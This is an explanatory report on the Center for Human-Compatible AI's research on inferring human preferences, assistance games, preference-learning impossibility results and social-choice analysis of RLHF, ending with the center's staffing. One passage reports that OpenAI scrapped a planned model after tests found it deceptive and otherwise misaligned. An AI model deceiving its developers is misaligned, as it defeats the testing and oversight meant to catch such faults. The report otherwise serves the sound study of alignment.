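# Interdisciplinary alignment research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI

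## Why Stuart Russell says alignment needs the social sciences

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has led since its founding in 2016. It works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with what people want or what is good for them, and draws on economics, cognitive science and philosophy as well as computer science.

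In its mission statement, CHAI says it wants to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Because the meaning of beneficial "depends on properties of humans", it says, the task "inevitably includes elements from the social sciences". Russell argues for this claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in later essays.

### The standard model and the alternative

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. The objective might be a destination for a route planner, or a reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a score) for a system that learns by trial and error. Economists, statisticians and control theorists set up their problems in much the same way. The approach works well in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. It also works when the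 machine is weak enough for someone to stop it and correct the objective.

Machines that pursue a fixed objective can go wrong in everyday situations. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview about his book *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport and then hears that their child is in the emergency room. A car whose only objective is to reach the airport would keep driving there. A human assistant sent out for coffee, by contrast, knows not to empty the bank account to buy it. Russell's real-world example is social media, where companies set algorithms to maximise clicks. He thinks the algorithms pushed users towards extreme tastes because people with extreme tastes click more predictably.

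Russell's alternative has three parts, which *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of the book, sets out:

- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences.
- The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here means a person's ranking of possible outcomes, which may differ from what the person says or does.

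The formal version is the assistance game. In the simplest case, there is one person and one robot, and the robot's job is to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. The robot begins with a probability for each reward function the person might have, and updates those probabilities as it watches the person act. This is close to inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. The difference, as Russell explains, is that in an assistance game people know the robot is there and can act to teach it.

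Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask before acting. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the owner. Acting at once has an expected value of −5, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and the owner always allows the good case and vetoes the bad one, the expected value is 5, so asking is best. If the owner instead judges wrongly with probability e in either case, the value of asking becomes 5(1−e) − 10e, or 5 − 15e, so asking is worse than doing nothing once e exceeds one third. The robot therefore needs to estimate how often people make mistakes even to decide whether to defer to them.

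In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, published that October. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that Russell first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. According to this account, he says people take the word to mean building machines that match us perfectly and know exactly what we want, a goal he considers unattainable. These remarks are translated, so the gist is more reliable than the phrasing.

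Russell's basic position is not new. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he called "provably aligned" a "deliberately provocative statement". In the 2019 interview he said that building in the right objective was "just fundamentally impossible", partly because people do not know their own preferences. For example, Russell had never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he did not know whether he would like it. He has given up a word that suggests a one-off fit, but the programme was always to build a machine that keeps learning what people want, which makes the study of people a permanent part of the work.

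### Why behaviour is not enough

Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour requires knowing how the two are related. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that if people were perfectly rational, "we would do all this just with mathematics". But people make mistakes. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo, presumably wanted to win, but an observer who assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude from his losing moves that he wanted to lose. To avoid that conclusion, the observer needs to know something about the limits of human calculation, which Russell calls a matter of "empirical psychology".

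Besides making errors, people act within layers of commitments. For example, someone answering an interviewer's question is not considering whether to trade stocks instead, and a machine that failed to account for this would misread nearly everything they did. People also disagree with one another, so a machine serving many people needs some rule for combining their preferences. Some want positional goods, such as being the richest person in the street, which are valuable only because others lack them, and a machine has to either count that kind of envy or disregard it. Preferences also change. In *If We Succeed*, Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average of the two, and warns that a machine might change people so that they want whatever is easiest to supply.

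These difficulties call for different kinds of help. Experiments can help explain how people err, but they can't settle whether envy should count or whether a person's earlier or later preferences should take priority. A group like CHAI should distinguish between these two kinds of question when recruiting, since an experimental psychologist may have no more to offer on the second than a programmer.

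What the machine needs in order to read preferences from behaviour is a human model: an explicit account of how people's beliefs, preferences and mistakes produce what they do. A very small one shows why it cannot do without one. Let a person choose between A and B, and let the chance of choosing A be

1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

where d is how much more the person values A than B, and b is how reliably the person follows their preferences. At b = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As b grows, the person almost always picks the option they value more. A negative b describes someone who tends to pick the option they value less. This is the two-option case of "Boltzmann rationality", which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning.

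Suppose the machine watches for a long time and finds that the person picks A 73% of the time.

| Reliability (b) | Value gap (d) | Chance of choosing A | What the person prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | A |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | A, half as strongly |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | B |

Only the product of b and d affects the choices, and it equals 1 in every row. More observations would make the 73% more precise but wouldn't change the table.

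Failing to distinguish a strong preference followed carelessly from a weak one followed carefully is often harmless. If b is the same for every choice a person makes, doubling it and halving all their valuations doesn't change how they rank the options. The ambiguity does harm when a machine has to compare people. Suppose two passengers each choose the window seat 73% of the time, and only one window seat is left. Their choices don't show which of them would mind missing it more. The bottom row is worse, because a machine that acts on it will give the person what they don't want.

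### The impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy, meaning what the person does in every situation. The paper assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly, so further watching cannot help.

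For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever the machine then does, there is some reward function under which its regret (how far it falls short of the best it could have done) is at least half the largest regret possible.

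The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that this does not help. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward R what p would do with −R. Give the reversed planner the reversed reward and the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

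The behaviour is identical, and the program is barely longer. The bottom row of the table is a small example, with b = −1 as the reversed planner and d = −1 as the reversed reward. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script, are simpler than the sensible one. The argument depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, since one could rig a language to make the sensible explanation short, but this offers little hope of avoiding the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must make "normative assumptions" that cannot come from observation.

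Russell accepts the logic but isn't much troubled by it. He told the Future of Life Institute that the chess champion Garry Kasparov could have wanted to lose every game and been so irrational that he kept playing the best moves. But someone who resigns whenever he can win in one move does not want to win in any meaningful sense. So Russell assumes what he calls "minimal rationality", which means that when a choice is obvious, people generally make the obvious choice. Offered a lump of coal or a $1,000 bill, they take the money because they prefer it. In the formula, this assumption makes b positive when the choice is easy, which rules out the bottom row.

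This seems right, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the mission statement. A psychology experiment is an observation of behaviour, so the theorem still applies when psychologists are hired. Overcoming it requires the assumption, which a computer scientist can write in one line. Psychologists are useful after that, because they can find out which choices are easy, how fast b falls as problems get harder, and which mistakes are not random. The last matters most, because no single value of b can represent a person who consistently overweights small probabilities or changes their mind when the wording changes.

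### The people who judge

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell reached a similar conclusion in OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) by starting from a training method. Developers ask people what they want or which answer is better, train a model on the replies, and optimise an AI system against that model. Any flaw in the replies passes into the system. Irving and Askell had reason to expect flaws because people's judgements of how wrong an action is can shift when the word "morally" appears in the question, and people choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complicated.

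In one alignment method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Irving and Askell proposed studying the judges directly by replacing the AI debaters with people. Researchers could then test whether judges reach the truth without waiting for AI systems good enough to debate. The work would need careful experimental design but no machine learning.

Part of this is out of date, since current models argue well enough to play the debaters themselves. The main point still holds, and in one way it is stronger than Russell's, because it does not require anyone to accept assistance games or to believe that a machine can infer preferences from behaviour. It applies wherever human judgment is part of training.

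### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aligning AI with human preferences. They doubt that a single scale can represent what a person values, because some values are hard to trade off against each other. They also argue that people construct preferences on the spot from their reasons and values, so the preferences a machine infers from choices are only a by-product. They add that preferences change with time and context, which makes them a poor target. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected help negotiate those standards. A commenter on *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?* objects that a machine serving only human preferences leaves out animals.

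Russell has part of an answer. By preferences he means rankings over complete futures, which cover far more than a record of choices, and he himself lists their instability among the open problems. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replied that the variety of human values is "far from impossible to handle", and gave the example of a simple utilitarian machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. Such a machine can handle people who want different things, but not a person whose own values can't be put on one scale, because the sum needs a number for each person.

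The objection weakens Russell's first principle more than his case for the social sciences. Lawyers, philosophers and political scientists would have to work out what a good assistant owes people and how those affected could agree on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want better models of humans, based on the idea that people make good use of limited time and attention. If they are right, CHAI needs a wider range of disciplines.

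### Could language models do without the theory?

The more awkward objection draws on Russell's own remark to the Future of Life Institute that everything people have ever written contains information about their preferences. He makes the same point about books in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. Developers have since trained language models on a large share of that writing. If a model can learn from text what people want and what mistakes they make, it is not obvious why anyone should write the theory down.

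There is some good evidence for this view. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on 10.7 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen much smaller models on the same data and found that 0.6 billion parameters could be enough to match Centaur on familiar experiments. Hiding the content of the questions and feedback removed about three quarters of what these models had learned, so they were not simply continuing a pattern of button presses.

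The models predicted new experiments less accurately than familiar ones. Eight comparable models had prediction errors between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments (lower is better), and between 0.788 and 1.033 on eighteen experiments from outside the training data. On those eighteen, only three of the fourteen models beat the best model that had received no psychological training. Oh and Gobet do not regard such models as theories, since the models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

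The assistants people use may be worse at predicting people than the models they are built from. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), including the Princeton cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, assembled data from 208,021 participants. They compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to be helpful (instruction training) or to reason. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations. Giving the model a participant's age, nationality and similar details made almost no difference. However, Centaur beat the model it was trained from by 0.28 on tasks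 it had not seen, so further training can help if the data are about behaviour. All the main comparisons used open model families, and the strongest commercial assistants might do better.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) studied what models choose for themselves rather than how well they predict people's choices. Across twelve models and a benchmark of 140,000 product choices, context shifted the models' choices in human-like ways. But it did not reliably shift the weight they gave to price and quality, even though an economic theory of human attention says it should. A model can therefore match people's choices through some other process, and the match may not hold in a new setting.

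Better prediction would not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer can perfectly predict everything the person will do, and the problem remains. If a language model gives the person exactly a 73% chance of choosing A, every row of the table is still consistent with that prediction.

Defenders of the objection can reply that text records more than choices. People also write about what they regret and complain about other people's bad decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hoped to build on people's frequent agreement about who is being irrational, and a language model could learn that agreement without anyone writing it down as a theory. This probably removes much of the case for coding human biases into machines by hand. But someone still has to test whether the model interprets people correctly when they make mistakes, and that takes experiments on people,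 like those behavioural scientists ran to produce Centaur's training data.

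## What cognitive science, economics and philosophy have each added

Six papers by CHAI researchers and their collaborators show what the center has borrowed from other fields, and for which questions.

| Research question | Field | What the CHAI work borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| How do people act when they know a machine is learning from them? | Cognitive science | A model of teaching |
| What will people choose, mistakes included? | Cognitive science | A theory of choice between gambles |
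| What should designers do when they can't write down everything they want? | Economics and law | The theory of incomplete contracts |
| How should a machine serve owners who disagree about the facts? | Economics | Harsanyi's theorem |
| What happens when developers pool conflicting judgements? | Social choice theory | The Borda count |
| Which rule for combining judgements should they use? | Social choice theory and philosophy | The comparison of voting rules |

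Collaborating takes more effort than reading, so it matters whether each result needed a joint team or only a computer scientist who had read the other field. Joint authorship shows that people from two departments took part, but not that both were needed. Better evidence is whether the work relied on something hard to get from published papers, such as skill at running experiments, or whether computer scientists later continued it alone.

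### Cognitive science: people as teachers

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person ignores the robot, which is a poor fit for an assistance game. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues replaced this assumption with a model of teaching that Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths published in 2014. In that model, a teacher picks examples that will lead the learner to the right belief, and the learner interprets them knowing why the teacher picked them.

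In the robot version, the person follows the Boltzmann model, choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q). β is the person's reliability (the earlier b), and Q is the team's expected performance after that action. Q includes the action's effect on the robot's beliefs, so an informative action scores higher. The robot applies the same formula in reverse to infer which goal would have made the observed action likely. Each side's best behaviour depends on the other's, so the method looks for a pair of strategies that suit each other.

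Fisac and colleagues used a simulated kitchen to compare a standard robot with one that expects the person to teach it. The person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that the goal is salad. When the person waits instead of adding spinach, which only salad needs, the robot that expects teaching infers soup, while the standard robot does not. They also reported the chance of cooking the right recipe when there were four possible recipes.

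| Reliability of the person (β) | Standard method | Teaching model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

No human took part. The simulated person in the right-hand column behaves exactly as the robot's model assumes, while the one in the middle column ignores the robot's beliefs, so the comparison changes both players at once. The 97% therefore measures how much teaching could help if people taught this way. It doesn't measure how well the robot would serve a real cook.

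Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games in which the robot can learn the goal from a single action. Suppose a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape X needs both new blocks at the side, and shape Y needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants X and puts a block at the side. Under the standard method, someone who wants X would certainly do this and someone who wants Y would do it half the time. If the robot gave X a probability of p beforehand, it now gives it

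2p / (1 + p)

If the robot starts out 20% sure of X, this raises it to only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and builds Y. The person could have done nothing that turn to prevent it. In the teaching model, the robot also reasons that someone who wanted Y could have removed all doubt by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean X. If the person chooses reliably enough, the robot becomes practically certain of X whatever it believed at first.

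Griffiths, a cognitive scientist, co-wrote both the 2014 model and the 2017 paper, which probably made the transfer quicker. But the model was already in print, and its mathematics could be learned by reading. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, both in an electrical and computer engineering department, extended it without a cognitive scientist.

Other alignment researchers doubt the approach because it may go badly wrong with people who are not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least becomes more responsive to what people do, however accurate the model is. That is a fair point about control, but a robot can respond strongly to a signal that nobody meant to send. Fernández Fisac and colleagues themselves raise another problem, which concerns conventions. If a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, the mathematics works equally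 well if the red button means blue and the blue button means red. People tend to settle on the obvious pairing, but researchers need experiments to find out what people consider obvious.

### Cognitive science: theory when data are scarce

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues tried to predict how often people choose one gamble over another. Psychologists had theories about this but little of the data that neural networks need. The team, which included Russell at Berkeley and Griffiths at Princeton, used a psychological model called BEAST to compensate for the lack of data. BEAST combines a gamble's expected value with four common biases, such as assuming the worst outcome.

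The researchers generated about 100,000 new gambling problems, used BEAST to predict the choices, and trained a neural network to reproduce these predictions. They then trained the network a little further on real human choices. On a 2015 competition with only 90 problems, the pretrained network had an error (mean squared error times 100) of 0.53, 24% lower than the best earlier method's 0.70. BEAST alone had an error of 0.99, and an ordinary neural network given the raw gambles had an error of 7.39. On the 2018 competition, the pretrained network's error was 0.48, 16% lower than that of the winning entry, which was by the same team.

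Bourgin and colleagues then collected a much larger dataset, with 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 problems. With 1% of the training data, the pretrained network had an error of 1.6, against 3.9 for one trained from scratch. With all of it, the advantage nearly disappeared, with errors of 0.945 and 0.947. Pretraining still made learning faster, but the psychological theory had mostly made up for a lack of data.

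BEAST's code was public, so a computer scientist could have done the pretraining alone. The dataset is a better argument for a joint team, because creating it meant designing the task, paying people so that their choices mattered to them, excluding those who kept clicking the same side of the screen, and recruiting about 16 participants per problem. Centaur, the model trained on 160 psychology experiments, may be another reason to put data before theory. A group with a question about ordinary choices should now probably start with existing data and a large model, and turn to theory for situations where few people have been studied or each observation is expensive.

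### Economics: contracts with gaps

Economists have long studied how a principal, such as an employer, can get an agent, such as a worker, to act in the principal's interest. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts are never complete. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

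In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers can't foresee everything, extra detail takes effort, and some of what they care about can't be measured. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them. The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments.

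The most useful lesson from economics comes from work on agents with several tasks. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, a strong reward for speed may make a self-driving car less considerate to other drivers, so the designer may do better to reward speed weakly or not at all, even though it is easy to measure.

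The second lesson comes from law. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Courts, customs and the worker's sense of shame supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can work out what the surrounding community would consider part of the job. They don't suggest programming in a rule about vases, because the right choice could change if the boxes held urgent medical supplies or the vase were sacred.

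One weakness of the analogy is that workers have interests of their own, while a machine gets its objective from its designer. In the economics paper *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain that economists usually take the agent's goals as given and ask how to motivate the agent, whereas AI designers have to decide what the goals should be. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict of interest still appears whenever the machine's reward differs from what the designer wants. Their argument supports the lesson about measurement, but it does less to support the legal half of the analogy, because a robot doesn't feel shame or fear being fired, and someone would have to build substitutes for those feelings.

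A computer scientist could have found the result about teachers in a textbook. The legal point is less likely to have come from reading, since according to the paper, legal scholars had to press it on economists. This is probably the clearest case among the six of a collaborator from another field changing a paper's content. But it produced only a research agenda, and progress has been slow. Seven years later, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still described the specific implications for language models as "underexplored".

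### Economics: owners who disagree about the facts

Principal-agent theory becomes harder with more than one principal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that an accurate and transparent system can still be misaligned if it serves one group at another's expense. The classic result on serving several people at once was published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955. As stated in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), if every individual and the social planner maximise expected utility, and the planner respects unanimous preferences, then the planner must be a kind of utilitarian who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

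Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that this fails when people hold different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting it gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to splitting, but no fixed pair of weights can produce it. With equal weights, the robot always splits the cake. If the weights are unequal enough to stop it splitting, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

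Under their theorem, the robot should instead judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's weight by the probability they had given to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, so Alice gets the cake. When everyone has the same beliefs, the relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

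The mathematics is right, but the result is less attractive than it first looks. The bet produces 30 units of value in total, whatever the colour, while splitting produces 40. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, and they agree to it only because at least one of them is mistaken. A machine that followed the theorem for years would give steadily less weight to whoever had been worse informed. Critch and Russell assume that the two have already heard each other's reasons and still disagree, which makes this easier to accept but doesn't remove the problem. The paper doesn't address whether a machine should respect that kind of agreement, which is a question for moral philosophers and welfare economists.

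This result did not need a joint team. Both authors were at Berkeley, and they write that the theorem "employs only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra", which they take as a sign that more easy results remain to be found. They may be right, but economists have also worked on the problem. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* describes a line of economic theory on combining preferences that are incomplete, meaning that a person can't rank some of the options. This theory is directly relevant to the objection by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that people's values don't fit on one scale. A group working on the problem would save time by asking an economist what has already been proved.

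### Social choice: the voting rule inside training

Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training Irving and Askell described. People compare pairs of responses, and developers pool the comparisons to fit a reward model that scores each response. Developers usually model the chance that a rater prefers one response to another with the two-option Boltzmann formula, setting b to 1 and d to the difference between the two scores. This treats disagreement between raters as noise around a single shared opinion. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters instead want different things, the scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

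Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

- A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6.
- B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7.
- C gets 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.

B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to B. Fitting the reward model to the same votes gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

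| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

One score per response can't match all three numbers, but the best-fitting scores exactly reproduce each response's average win rate. B wins 70% of its comparisons overall (40% against A and 100% against C), and A wins 60%. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by average win rate, which is the Borda ranking.

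B may well be the better answer, because nobody ranks it last and two raters rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda favours broadly acceptable options, and that critics think it rewards blandness. Reasonable people can disagree about whether that is desirable, but developers who fit a reward model have usually made the choice without noticing.

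C's role in the example is harder to defend. Every rater puts B and C next to each other, which makes them "clones" in voting theory. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two, so a developer who sampled a second, worse version of B would change which answer wins. This is a practical worry because chatbots often produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to responses that are close to many others, but someone still has to decide when two responses count as close.

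Another problem is that comparisons don't show how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot, most of whose users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it is worth 1.2 on average, yet four fifths of comparisons go against it. They also proved that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons. Collecting more information from each person might fix this, but changing the voting rule won't. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to reveal the mix of preferences in a population. How long someone takes to answer can also indicate how much they care.

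Later work has limited the Borda result. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly, and a score for each response that can be set independently of the others. Real reward models score new responses by their features, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model ranks a response above one that every rater prefers, which Borda would never do. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model, which produces Copeland's rule instead. That rule counts head-to-head victories and would choose A in the example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows majority preferences when a single evaluator labels each comparison, unlike the example, where five people judge every pair. The claim that RLHF is a Borda count is therefore too strong, and identifying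 the rule a company is using requires knowing how it collected and cleaned its labels.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) worked out how bad the Borda winner can be. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and β measures how reliably raters pick what they prefer, the best possible average utility is at most

(β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β))²

times what the Borda winner provides. This comes to about 1.2 when β is 1 and 6.4 when β is 5. It seems odd that more reliable raters make the guarantee worse. The reason is that hesitation carries information: a rater who wavers between two answers probably doesn't mind much, while one who never wavers reveals only an order. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents an alternative that picks responses at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other mixture would beat it in a majority comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that this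 comes with the best worst-case guarantee possible when β is large. In the example it would always choose A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had been told to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts written to trick a chatbot. The best new version, which scored each response near the bottom of its range, did so on 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this cautious scoring, the new method did worse than the old one, at 32.1%, so the gain came from scoring cautiously where raters disagreed. The test covered only reward models, not finished chatbots.

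Siththaranjan and two colleagues, all computer scientists, plainly learned what they needed from other fields by reading. The mathematics they used was much older. Halpern and colleagues trace the key identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and then through several independent rediscoveries. Siththaranjan's group added the insight that it applied to chatbots, which required knowing how developers train them.

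### Philosophy: choosing the rule on purpose

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose the rule for combining people's feedback. It is a position paper with no experiments, and it grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. Its twelve authors include Russell and other computer scientists, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, philosophers from Maryland and Ghent, and a mathematician.

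Their simplest proposal changes one step of RLHF. Several people rank the same responses, a stated voting rule combines their rankings, and developers train the reward model on the combined ranking. In another version, a model learns to predict each kind of person's ratings, and the predictions are then combined for a sample that represents everyone the system affects. Developers could then correct for a pool of raters that is too rich or too young, for example.

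The choice of voting rule can change the result. In one of the paper's examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three respectable rules produce three different orders. Rules also differ in how easily people can manipulate them. Suppose two raters give a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the scores are averaged, an honest vote gives 5, but the third rater can lower the result to 4 by voting 0. If the median is used, the result is 6 either way, so the third rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

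Voting theory can establish facts like these, but it can't determine which properties matter most. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether an expert's rating should count for more than a layperson's, and who should speak for small children and animals, who can't fill in a rating form. The analogy with elections also fails in places. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites the objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endless responses and changes as developers train it.

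A joint team made more sense here than for the Borda theorem, because the paper's value lies in its range of questions, and researchers from any single field would not have asked all of them. A lab that needs only voting theory can more easily hire a computer scientist who knows the subject, since computational social choice is a branch of computer science and has had its own regular workshop since 2006. The lab would still need a philosopher, or someone equally used to arguing about fairness, to help decide whose ratings should count and defend that decision to the people it leaves out.

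## How CHAI is organised, and the alternatives

CHAI gave most of its permanent places to computer scientists. In September 2026, its *Our People* page listed ten core faculty (the professors under the heading "Faculty"), eight in computer science and two, Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo, in psychology. The economists and philosophers were all among the 30 affiliates, who hold their posts and do their main work elsewhere.

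| Field | Core faculty | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and AI | 8 | 17 |
| Psychology and behavioural science | 2 | 2 |
| Philosophy | 0 | 3 |
| Economics and law | 0 | 3 |
| Politics, sociology and public policy | 0 | 4 |
| Writing | 0 | 1 |

Some people would fit in more than one row. Gillian Hadfield, for example, has degrees in law and economics and a post in an engineering school.

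The three philosophers work on questions that matter to CHAI. Lara Buchak argues that ethics should give great weight to the worse-off, Niko Kolodny writes about the value of democracy, and Wesley Holliday studies voting theory. Economics is less well represented, and Demian Pouzo is the only affiliate with a post in an economics department. His interests are econometrics, economic theory and macroeconomics, but a group studying whether a machine should honour a bet like Alice and Bob's would want a welfare economist.

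Involving these fields only through affiliates takes few resources, and it was enough for some of CHAI's work. Neither the Borda theorem nor the extension of Harsanyi's theorem required an economist on site. The arrangement works less well for deciding whose ratings should count, because someone has to keep raising that question while engineers design the system, and an affiliate with a full-time job in another department has little reason to be there.

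A list of names also doesn't show who is working together. CHAI's page still describes Lombrozo as a Berkeley professor who "will be joining" Princeton in July 2018, and it lists Serina Chang as both an assistant professor at Berkeley and a current postdoc at Microsoft. Yet CHAI does update the page, since it includes a doctoral student who started in autumn 2025. Anyone thinking of joining or funding a center like this could learn more by asking which of the listed professors have jointly supervised a student or written a paper together in the past two years.

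### What Dragan, Griffiths and Halpern brought

Anca Dragan trained in robotics and runs a Berkeley laboratory on how robots and people interact. With Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, she wrote the 2016 paper that introduced assistance games, then called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, Russell (2020) identified four papers as the first attempts at assistance games with actual humans. Dragan co-wrote all four, and Griffiths co-wrote one. A good deal of CHAI's early research on people therefore came from a roboticist, so a founder has reason to consider researchers other than psychologists for this work.

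Dragan has since moved most of her effort to industry. In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, she announced that she was taking leave from Berkeley to become director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, because growing AI capabilities had convinced her to work on alignment there too. In the abstract of her 2025 lecture *What to optimize for*, she traced her path from robot arms to Google's Gemini model and called the question of what to optimise "deeper and harder" than that of how to optimise it.

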